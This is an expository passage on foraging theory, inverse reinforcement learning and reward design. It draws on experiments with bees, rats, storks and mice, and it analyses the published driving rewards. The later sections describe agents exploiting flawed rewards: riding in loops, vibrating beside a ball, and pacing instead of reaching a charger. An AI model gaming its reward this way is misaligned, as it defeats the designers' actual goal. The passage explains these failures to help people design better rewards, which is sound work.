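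Such rules can be compatible with the theorem, which specifies when it is best to leave a patch but not how an animal works that out. Leaving after a certain time without food can come close to the best policy if the animal chooses that time well. Half of the human participants did not choose it well, typically searching for about 10 seconds after their last find, compared with 4 seconds in the other half. People who stayed longer in each patch earned less overall.

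### Why foragers stay too long

Many experiments have found that people and animals stay longer than the theorem prescribes. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) let eight rats press a lever for sugar water. Each press gave a little less than the one before, and a rat could move on to a fresh supply by poking its nose into a hole and waiting. The rats stayed longer when the wait was 30 seconds than when it was 10, but they made about 3.4 more presses per visit than would have maximised their rate of reward.

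One explanation is that larger rewards have diminishing returns, so a fresh patch is less attractive to the rat than its volume of sugar water suggests. Another is that rats discount later rewards, and a third is that they fail to account for delays after a reward. Kane and colleagues designed experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

The experimenters first doubled every reward and every delay. This leaves all the rates unchanged, so the theorem predicts no difference, but the rats made about 1.9 more presses per visit. The experimenters then moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, keeping each press at 15 seconds in total. Diminishing returns predict no difference here either, yet the rats left 2.3 presses earlier. The timing of the reward therefore mattered, as it would if rats discount rewards or ignore the wait that follows them. A further experiment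 with eight other rats lengthened only the wait after each reward, from 3 to 12 seconds. These rats left 1.4 presses earlier, so they were not ignoring that wait.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting was the model that fitted best across the experiments. It treats short-term and long-term rewards separately, so it can give extra weight to an immediate reward. For some rats, the discounting estimated from foraging predicted choices between small early rewards and large late ones as accurately as a model fitted directly to those choices. However, *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* found that four monkeys were more patient when foraging than when choosing between delayed rewards, so a discount rate measured in one task may not apply to the other.

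In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, a large sample of rats stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when delays were long, so a general reluctance to leave cannot explain both errors.

Scholey and colleagues started from a different observation: the same forager leaves identical patches at quite different times. They reanalysed two experiments with 39 and 29 people, and the travel-time data from Kane and colleagues' eight rats. The standard deviation of a forager's leaving times was typically 20 to 50% of the average, and it did not shrink with practice. Their model makes leaving a matter of chance:

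probability of leaving = 1/(1 + exp(c + B × current reward))

Here c is a fixed bias and B is the weight the forager gives to the current reward. With c = −3 and B = 0.5, the forager has a 12% chance of leaving when the reward is 10, 50% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 2. With B = 1, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the reward falls to 3. Foragers had a higher B in poorer environments, which made them stay longer there. Scholey and colleagues suggest that foragers overstay because they set B too high for the environment's average reward, which they could do even if they knew that average exactly.

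Variable timing can also make a longer average stay the better policy. Suppose that the forager with bushes four minutes apart ends half its visits two minutes earlier than it intends and half two minutes later. Leaving early lowers its rate of reward more than leaving late, because the bush yields most at the start. The forager then does best to aim for about 4.9 minutes instead of 4. Part of the apparent mistake of staying too long may therefore be a sensible allowance for error, though the best aim depends on how much the forager's timing varies.

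### Learning the average, and choosing the next patch

Charnov's theorem assumes the average rate is known, but a forager in a new place has to learn it. Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, studied how people learn it, using a game in which players choose between harvesting apples from the current tree and moving to a new one. In the version described in *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability*, moving takes 6 or 12 seconds, and each harvest from a tree shrinks to 88% or 94% of the previous one.

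Constantino and Daw compared two accounts of learning. In the first, people keep a running average of past rewards and leave when the tree yields less than that. A common rule for updating such an average is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest reward − old estimate)

With α = 0.1, a reward of 8 raises an estimate of 5 to 5.3. Travel brings no reward, so the estimate then falls to 4.77 after one second and 4.29 after two. Long trips therefore lower the threshold and lead to longer stays, without any separate calculation of travel time. The second account was temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that gradually learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The running average explained people's decisions better in both experiments.

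A single average is enough in this game because every new tree offers the same prospects. In the Bellman equation, the value of leaving depends on the value of the state it leads to, which here is always the same. If the forager knows which patch comes next, that value can vary, and the best threshold for leaving varies with it.

Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, tested this with 60 people who played a game in which they sailed between three islands and dug for gold. Digging depleted an island's gold, which built up again while they were away. The gold recovered at a different speed on each island. In some rounds they chose which island to visit next, and in others they were sent to one at random.

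| | Free choice | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the fastest-refilling island | 36.6% | 32.8% |
| Average gold per action | 47.5 | 45.4 |
| Gold from the last dig before leaving | 48.8 | 44.4 |

People left the islands with more gold remaining when they had a free choice than when their choice was forced. The theorem can explain this by the higher average alone, so Hall-McMaster and colleagues compared statistical models of each decision to leave. In the free-choice rounds, a model that also included the better of the other two islands' past reward rates fitted 23 people best, while one with only the overall average fitted 10 best. But adding information about the other islands also improved predictions in the forced-choice rounds, so the models did not show that being able to choose changed how people decided.

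Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, provide clearer evidence that people plan ahead. In their task, the gold on three islands changed gradually, and each boat went to its usual destination 80% of the time. They recruited 150 people and analysed data from 127. People left sooner when they expected more gold elsewhere, and this effect was stronger in those whose choice of boats showed more planning. For a forager who plans, the average rate still determines how much reward is given up per unit of time, but it also helps to know how much reward to expect at particular destinations.

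### When intake per minute is the wrong currency

An animal that feeds its young or risks starving may need a different currency from energy per minute. Alejandro Kacelnik trained parent starlings to collect mealworms from a feeder that released them more and more slowly, and he varied the feeder's distance from the nest. He compared the birds' loads with the loads that different currencies predicted, and one currency fitted better than the others.

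Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin pointed out in the late 1970s that a biologist whose model fails can keep revising it until it fits. The freedom to change the currency carries this danger, so a new currency is more convincing if it predicts something that the old one could not.

How much food an animal needs can determine which option it should choose, even when the options have the same average rate. Suppose a small bird can spend the last hour before dark at a place that always gives 10 seeds, or at one that gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 10 seeds an hour, so a bird that maximises its rate of intake has no preference. If the bird needs 8 seeds to survive the night, it should choose the steady place, where it is certain to survive, over the variable one, where it has a 50% chance. If it needs 15, it should choose the variable place, because it still has a 50% chance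 there and would certainly die at the steady one.

A summed reward can express the goal of surviving the night if the state includes the bird's energy reserves and the time left before dark. The reward is 1 if the bird is alive at dawn and 0 otherwise. Eating a seed earns no reward directly, and the seed's value depends on how close the bird is to having enough energy to last the night.

Thomas Caraco and his colleagues reported in 1980 that juncos, small North American songbirds, preferred a fixed amount of food to a variable one when they were well fed, but preferred the variable one when they were short of food. Maximising intake cannot explain the switch, because hunger doesn't change how much food each option gives on average.

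Later experiments often failed to find the same switch, and in a 2013 review Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden judged the evidence for it weak. The survival argument still holds for a bird facing starvation, but it may describe few of the choices animals make in experiments. Travel time can also affect an animal's attitude to risk. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* used two patches with the same average yield. One dropped pellets on a standard schedule, and the other skipped half the deliveries at random and doubled the rest. Which patch the rats preferred depended on whether travel took 5 or 30 seconds. An animal may also avoid variable food because it remembers only its last few meals, so its choices alone may not reveal what it is maximising.

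## Working out which reward an animal maximises

A biologist who models an animal's choices has to specify a reward, and the choices alone rarely determine which one to use. For example, researchers have explained the behaviour of bees with several different rewards.

### A reward assumed for bumblebees

In experiments by the ecologist Leslie Real, bumblebees chose between blue and yellow artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. One in three yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the others were empty, so both colours gave 2 microlitres on average. Yet they made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real swapped the colours, the bees changed their preference within three visits.

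In *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski reproduced these choices with a simple learner. Their model bee predicts the reward from each colour and updates the prediction after each visit, using the running-average rule from the apple-harvesting game. It is more likely to visit the colour with the higher prediction. With a learning rate α of 0.9, it made 83% of its visits to blue flowers. Montague, Dayan, Person and Sejnowski published a fuller version in 1995, in which the bee flies over a simulated three-dimensional field.

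In both versions, the reward rises with the amount of nectar but flattens out at larger amounts. Like the square-root reward that makes an agent cautious, this curve gives the bee a reason to prefer blue even though the average amount of nectar is the same.

Stuart Russell objected that modellers assume such rewards instead of finding them out, first in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) and then with Andrew Ng in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A bee might weigh nectar against flight distance, time and the danger from wind and predators. Nobody knows the weights in advance, so Ng and Russell proposed inferring the reward from behaviour.

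### Energy per second or energy per joule

Honeybees often fly home with a partly empty crop, the pouch in which they carry nectar, even when the flowers still have plenty. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, tested whether a different currency could explain this. They trained 12 honeybees to collect sugar solution from three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive, and refilled each flower after every visit. They used a sliding cover to control how long each bee had to fly between flowers, from about 4 to 50 seconds on average.

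Let G be the energy in the nectar a bee brings home, C the energy it spends on the whole trip and T the time the trip takes, including unloading in the hive. The two currencies are

rate = (G − C)/T

efficiency = (G − C)/C

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues assumed that each milligram of nectar a bee carries raises the energy it uses in flight by about 1%, so every flower it visits makes the rest of the trip take more energy. The table applies their formulas and average measurements to a bee that flies for 20 seconds between flowers.

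| Flowers visited | Length of trip, in minutes | Net joules per second | Net joules per joule spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14.5 | 0.20 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20.3 | 0.22 | 9.7 |
| 55 | 33.7 | 0.25 | 8.7 |

A bee that maximises its rate should visit 55 flowers, about enough to fill its crop, while one that maximises efficiency should go home after 19.

The bees' actual loads were much closer to the efficiency predictions. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues made a separate prediction for each bee, the efficiency formula's errors were no larger than chance would explain, while the rate formula clearly failed. Efficiency still fitted better than rate when they doubled or halved the assumed energy use. But the match was loose, as the bees visited only about two-thirds of a flower more for each extra flower the efficiency formula predicted.

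Maximising efficiency can bring a hive the most nectar if, as Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggest, a worker can do only a limited amount of flying before she wears out. Suppose she can spend 1,000 joules in her foraging life. Trips of 19 flowers would bring in a net 9,900 joules over about 14 hours, while trips of 55 flowers would bring in a net 8,700 joules over about 10 hours. Maximising efficiency gives the largest total when energy is limited, and maximising the rate does so when time is limited, so the choice of currency depends on which runs out first.

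*Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* challenges the part of the formula that counts energy spent. Among bees carrying the same weight, metabolic rate rose with the rate at which the food source supplied sugar, so something other than the load must have raised it. This is a serious problem for the efficiency account, because if carrying nectar took no extra energy, a bigger load would always be more efficient, as it spreads the energy used on the journey over more flowers. Josué Núñez proposed another explanation in 1982, that bees return early to exchange information with other workers.

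### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues compared two currencies they had chosen beforehand. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher instead starts from the behaviour and looks for every reward function that would make it optimal. In the basic version, the researcher knows the animal's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, and assumes the policy is optimal.

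Ng and Russell derived the condition that the rewards must meet. Write the rewards of all the states as a list, R. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the animal follows its policy, and P_a the table when it takes action a instead. The Bellman equation gives the values of the states under the policy:

V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The policy is optimal if no single change of action would lead to states with a higher expected value, which means that P_πV is at least as large as P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

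(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the animal does, since it has no reason to prefer any other policy. The same is true if the reward is 5 in every state.

Very different rewards can satisfy the condition. Suppose a bee can fly to clover or heather on each step, wherever it is, and always chooses clover. The condition then reduces to R(clover) ≥ R(heather). Rewards of 1 for clover and 0 for heather satisfy it, and so do 0.001 and 0, or −1 and −100. The bee's choices therefore don't show whether it strongly prefers clover, slightly prefers it or is avoiding something terrible in the heather.

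Researchers need further assumptions to choose among these rewards. They can require that the observed policy be the only optimal one, which rules out zero for both flowers but still allows 0.001 for clover and 0 for heather. Ng and Russell instead pick the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, within some limit on the size of rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the bee's rewards are 1 for clover and −1 for heather, and the size of those numbers comes from the limit. Ng and Russell also add an adjustable penalty for large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours a reward that is zero in most states. That suits an animal that cares about a few things, such as food and a nest, but would mislead a researcher studying one that cares a little about many.

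Mistakes can provide more information than perfect behaviour does. Many later methods assume that an animal usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and that small mistakes are more common than large ones. A standard formula makes the probability of each action proportional to

exp(value of the action / temperature)

A high temperature makes the animal's choices more random. If a bee visits clover 85% of the time, the difference in value between the two plants is 1.73 times the temperature. A bee that visits clover 60% of the time has a weaker preference or a higher temperature.

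Even this does not identify the reward, because many rewards still lead to the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can resolve the ambiguity for this kind of agent by watching it pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. Biologists can often change an animal's surroundings, though rarely its discount factor.

A second environment can also help distinguish between models of learning. Dubois, Pasquaretta and colleagues (2021), in *A model of resource partitioning between foraging bees based on learning*, simulated bumblebees that learn routes between flowers. In one model, bees learned only from finding nectar, and in another they also learned from finding empty flowers. In both models, the bees developed routes about as good as those of seven real bees that had foraged alone. But when two simulated bees shared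 flowers in separate patches, those that learned only from finding nectar visited empty flowers more and more often, while those that also learned from empty flowers visited them less.

### How wrong assumptions distort the reward

Every method that infers reward from behaviour needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out. If the assumption is wrong, the method usually still produces a reward, but the error makes that reward inaccurate.

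It is easy to make such a mistake about discounting. Suppose a jay can eat 4 berries at a near bush or fly two steps further to a bush with 10. It values every berry equally and discounts with γ = 0.5, so the far bush is worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the jay stops at the near one. A biologist who assumes γ = 0.9 calculates that the far bush is worth 8.1. To explain the jay's choice, she has to conclude that those 10 berries are worth no more than 4.9 ordinary ones, perhaps because they taste bad or a hawk hunts nearby.

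The inferred reward fits everything the biologist has seen, but it fails when the situation changes. If she puts the two bushes side by side and adds 2 berries to the smaller one, she would predict from this reward that the jay will eat the 6 berries, but it eats the 10. *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) treats the discount factor as another unknown. This avoids assuming a wrong value, but it leaves more combinations of reward and discounting that could explain the same behaviour.

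Assumptions about rationality can also lead a researcher to infer the wrong reward. Suppose two birds have the same reward but one chooses more erratically. A researcher who assumes that both have the same temperature will conclude that the erratic bird cares less about the difference between its options. If an animal makes systematic mistakes, such as forgetting where it hid its food, a researcher who assumes that it plans well may conclude that it does not want the food.

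### Inferred rewards for storks and mice

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, tried to separate preferences from randomness in the autumn movements of white storks. Their method sorted 140 yearly tracks from 79 birds into groups with different rewards, and also into groups with different temperatures. A model with four rewards and three temperatures scored better than models with a single temperature on a statistical criterion that penalises extra groups.

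Younger storks were more likely to belong to a group whose reward favoured migrating southwest, and older storks to one whose reward favoured staying in the north. Birds in the largest group, which contained 66 tracks, stayed put on most steps and travelled 8 to 18 kilometres a day on average, while those in the group with the most direct routes travelled 43 to 58.

These rewards summarise where the storks went, but they may not show that young and old storks want different things. Zhu and colleagues note that older birds may be able to stay because they win the competition for local food. In that case, both age groups might have the same reward, food, and differ only in their ability to get it. Because the model uses the same transition probabilities for every bird, a difference in opportunity would appear as a difference in preference.

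A similar doubt applies to the temperatures. Within each reward group, birds with higher temperatures moved less directly and tended to be further ahead on the route. An earlier study of 27 young storks found that birds at the front of the flock circled less regularly in rising air, apparently because they were searching for lift. The apparent randomness in the model may therefore be a useful search that its reward does not include.

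Laboratory studies can compare an inferred reward with data other than behaviour. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of mice exploring an arena, with no food or other reward from the experimenters. Earlier researchers had divided the movements into short units, such as grooming and sniffing, and recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next one as the action, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences without using the dopamine recordings.

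The average inferred reward for each pair of units correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine level. That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to have found the one true reward. The inferred spread of the reward also resembled that of the dopamine recordings, but this is less surprising because they chose a skewed distribution for the reward on the grounds that dopamine signals are skewed.

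Dopamine may also measure something other than reward. In the bee model of Montague and colleagues, the neuron that drives learning signals the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted, and many neuroscientists interpret dopamine in the same way. If an animal fully expects a large reward, its prediction error is zero when the reward arrives. Even a perfectly inferred reward might therefore correlate only weakly with dopamine.

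### Reward and evolutionary fitness

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but an animal cannot learn from its number of descendants, because that information comes too late. It learns from signals it receives during its life, such as sweetness, pain and warmth. Rats, for example, will drink water sweetened with saccharin, although it gives them no energy. If the rat were a designed agent, fitness would be its performance measure and the sweet taste would be part of its training signal.

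David Ackley and Michael Littman showed in 1991 how evolution could produce such signals. Each of their simulated creatures inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life, while the other chose its actions and learned from changes in the rating. The programmers did not specify which situations were good. Creatures whose inherited ratings led them to food and away from predators left more offspring, so those ratings became more common. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longer than those that could do only one.

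Evolution might also favour a reward that differs from fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated a creature that did best when its reward penalised thirst, although only hunger affected its fitness score. A biologist who correctly inferred that reward from the creature's behaviour would be wrong to conclude that avoiding thirst contributes to fitness directly.

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) kept the reward equal to the amount of nectar and let the learning rule evolve. Each simulated bee made 100 landings in a field of blue and yellow flowers. One colour gave more nectar on average, and the colours swapped roles at some point in the bee's life. The bees that collected the most nectar were the most likely to become parents. Their offspring inherited their learning rules, with mutations, but not what their parents had learned.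 After 500 generations, five of ten populations had evolved bees that learned well.

The researchers then gave these bees a choice like the one in Real's experiment. Every flower of one colour held 0.5 microlitres of nectar, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none. The bees preferred the constant colour, although the reward function had no curvature that would favour it. Bees that had evolved without variable flowers also preferred the constant colour.

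Fast learning explains the preference. The evolved bees had a learning rate of about 0.8, which helped them react when the colours swapped roles. Suppose a bee expects 0.5 from both colours and lands on an empty flower of the variable type. Its prediction for that colour falls to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.1. The bee then mostly avoids the colour, so it gets few chances to correct the prediction. A full flower raises the prediction to 0.82, but the next empty one lowers it to 0.16. Niv and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, any learning rate above zero produces some preference for the constant flower, and the preference grows with the rate.

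This result weakens the case for the curved reward in the earlier bee models. A biologist who assumed that Niv's bees knew the average yield of each colour would wrongly infer a curved reward from their choices. The two explanations make different predictions about a bee that averaged over hundreds of visits. It would be almost indifferent between the colours if its reward were the amount of nectar, but it would still prefer the constant colour if its reward flattened out as nectar increased.

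### Whether an animal has a single reward

Trying to work out which reward an animal maximises assumes that it maximises one. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem behind the reward hypothesis but argue that biological goals violate two of its axioms.

Hamidi and Deacon base their argument against completeness on evolution. Selection does not push all organisms towards one best design, and a grass and a grasshopper both survive in their own niches without either being better. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, does not rank all outcomes. But the completeness axiom concerns one agent's preferences among its own options, and a grasshopper could rank all its own options even if nobody can say whether it is better than a grass.

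The argument against independence concerns drives such as hunger, thirst and the need for warmth. Hamidi and Deacon concede that one number can combine several drives, and that the state can account for changes in their importance. They object that a drive often works as a limit, because body temperature or blood acidity can be lethal outside a safe range. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit has a constrained goal, like the courier robot with an energy limit, and such goals can violate independence.

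This second argument is stronger, but it applies only if the animal limits its risk on average. An animal facing a lethal limit need not do this. The small bird that needs enough seeds to survive the night is one example, and a reward of 1 for being alive at dawn expresses its goal completely. To support the objection, biologists would need to find animals whose preference between two choices reverses when the same safe option is mixed into both.

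Hamidi and Deacon also point out that evolution does not fully explain an animal's reward. A reward for eating may come from the body's need to keep its energy reserves within a certain range, and evolution may have set that range. But evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon trace this ability to chemical processes that sustain one another, and they regard it as the root of an organism's goals. Their theory is about how goals first arose, so it could be right whether or not a reward describes what a particular bee does.

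Others use reward only to describe behaviour, regardless of how the animal decides what to do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences, quotes Ng and Russell's remark that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. A policy for a honeybee would list how many flowers to visit for every combination of flight time, nectar concentration and distance from the hive. The efficiency formula replaces this list with one ratio. The bee does not have to calculate the ratio, and might instead go home when flying becomes too tiring.

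A reward that gives +1 for whatever the animal did would also fit its behaviour, but it would be as long as the list of the animal's actions and would predict nothing new. The efficiency formula is more useful because it predicted the loads of 12 bees across a wide range of flight times without a separate adjustment for each bee. *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986) then applied the same approach to changes in travel time and nectar flow. If the doubts about the energy needed to carry nectar are correct, however, the formula may have predicted the loads for the wrong reason, and it could fail where the real cause and the weight of the load no longer change together.

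## How designers write reward functions

Unlike a biologist, a designer starts with the behaviour she wants and has to write a reward that will produce it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating reward design, gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds.

She first decides what to score. Here she might measure how close the gripper is to the cube, how high the cube is and whether it stays there. She then gives each measurement a weight:

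r = w₁ × reach + w₂ × lift + w₃ × hold

Next she trains an agent on this reward and watches what it does. If the arm lifts the cube and immediately drops it, she might raise w₃ and train again. Researchers jokingly call this loop "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

The designer judges a reward by the behaviour that comes out of training, not by how many points the agent collects. She is looking for the reward R that maximises

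E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm A produces when trained on R, and F is the performance measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto carried out this search exhaustively for their simulated creature. Because the formula includes A, the best reward can depend on the learner as well as on the wish.

For real-world tasks, even listing what the reward function should score is hard. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The right weights also depend on whose interests count, and may differ between a taxi company and a private owner or between countries.

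### Rewards for success alone

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. It is usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which often matches the performance measure exactly. A dense reward gives the agent information on most steps, as the three-part reward for the robot arm does.

An agent with a sparse reward learns nothing about the task until it succeeds by accident. If success takes the right choice between two actions on 20 steps in a row, an agent that gets 19 right earns 0, the same as if it got none right. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million runs.

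*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a task in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. By the end of training, agents rewarded only for success succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5 × 5 grid. On an 8 × 8 grid, with the same algorithm and number of training episodes, they succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Hand-written bonuses for intermediate steps raised that rate to 100%.

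Such hints do not always help. In another of the tasks, where the agent must find its way through four rooms, hand-written bonuses lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%.

### How a bonus for progress goes wrong

Adding extra rewards as hints is called reward shaping. The most natural hint is a bonus for getting closer to the goal, but this can fail badly if there is no penalty for moving away again.

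Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger. It earns 10 for arriving, which ends the run, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the charger. Going straight there earns 5 + 10 = 15. But the robot can also earn 1 every two steps by stepping forward and then back. If a run can last 100 steps, it earns the most by going back and forth for 94 steps and then walking to the charger, for a total of 47 + 5 + 10 = 62.

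If the run has no time limit and γ is 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.3. Going straight to the charger is worth only about 14.5, so the best policy never reaches it. If γ is 0.9, going back and forth is worth about 5.3 and going straight to the charger about 10.7, so the robot goes straight there. A designer who tests the bonus with a short effective horizon could therefore miss the flaw.

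In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise movement away from it. The agent learned to ride in a loop, because part of every lap brought it closer to the goal and earned more reward.

A bonus for balancing could also lead to circling, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, an agent that has collected enough reward for staying upright may do better not to turn.

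David Andre and Astro Teller built a soccer robot and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed both this robot and the bicycle in a 1999 paper on reward shaping.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to charge the agent for losing ground. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

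F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives F in addition to the ordinary reward. Over three steps, starting in s₀, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. In a run that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot change its starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change which policy is best.

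For the robot and its charger, let Φ be minus the distance to the charger. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward, from distance 5 to 4, earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back earns −0.95. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 5 whether the robot goes straight to the charger or goes back and forth forever, but it also earns the reward for arriving only if it goes straight there.

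| Robot | Return with a bonus of 1 per step forward | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the charger | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Goes back and forth forever | 50.3 | 5 |

When a run ends after N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on when and where the run stopped, so the argument needs a condition that removes it. The term disappears if the potential is zero in every terminal state, as it is at the charger.

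Forgetting this condition can bring the original problem back. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 from every potential, so that the charger has a potential of −20 and the start −25. The shaping rewards for going back and forth forever then add up to 25. Going straight to the charger earns about 6 from shaping and 9.6 for arriving, so the robot again does better by staying away. If the designer resets the charger's potential to zero, shaping adds up to 25 whether the robot goes to the charger or stays away, and the reward for arriving makes going there the better choice.

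Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward that depends only on the state, action and next state, but isn't potential-based, changes the best policy for the worse in some environment. So no other form is guaranteed to be safe when the designer doesn't know how the environment works. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, show that in endless tasks potential-based shaping also preserves the whole ranking of behaviours, as long as they all have the same distribution of starting states.

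The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, because the speed of learning depends on the choice of Φ. The ideal potential is the optimal value v∗. By the Bellman equation, the expected shaped reward, r + γv∗(s′) − v∗(s), is then zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately. A designer who knew v∗ would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of v∗ can still help.

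Adding v∗ itself to the reward is the mistake that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* defines. An agent that earns v∗ on every step benefits from staying in a promising state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it only for getting to a better one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for a tracking task, where the agent gets a direct reward for being close to the target and a potential-based reward for improving.

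Many algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start at the potentials. The hint therefore works like an initial guess that experience can correct, which fits Sutton and Barto's advice to keep such knowledge out of the reward.

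### Checking published rewards for driving

To learn how researchers write rewards in practice, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten in detail and applied eight simple checks.

The first check is for hints mixed in with the goal. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included hints, such as a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 rewards came from publications studied in detail, and none of those eight publications separated the hints from the goal or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy.

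The second check compares a run in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Almost anyone would prefer the first. Nine of the ten rewards came with enough information for the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total. Such a reward is easy to write by accident. If a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a collision, crashing after five kilometres earns 30 points and staying parked earns none.

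A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too much risk. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving is then as good as staying parked when the probability p of success satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres, an agent that maximises this reward would drive rather than stay parked even if it crashed about every 56 kilometres.

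Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where road standards don't apply. The estimates for human drivers are rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

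One defence of these rewards is that a heavy penalty for crashing would teach an untrained agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use a small penalty as a temporary training signal and raise it to its proper weight as the agent improves. Most of the publications with shaped rewards judged their agents by other measures, such as how often they crashed. That makes the rewards less worrying, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a crash was caused by the reward or by incomplete training.

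Only one of the ten publications studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details. Eight teams also explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A designer who does this may overfit the reward, settling on one that works well with the algorithm she tested it on and badly with others.

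Booth and colleagues tested this with a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry and thirsty creature, using the same measure and the same kind of reward. They trained agents with different settings on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the results for each setting. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

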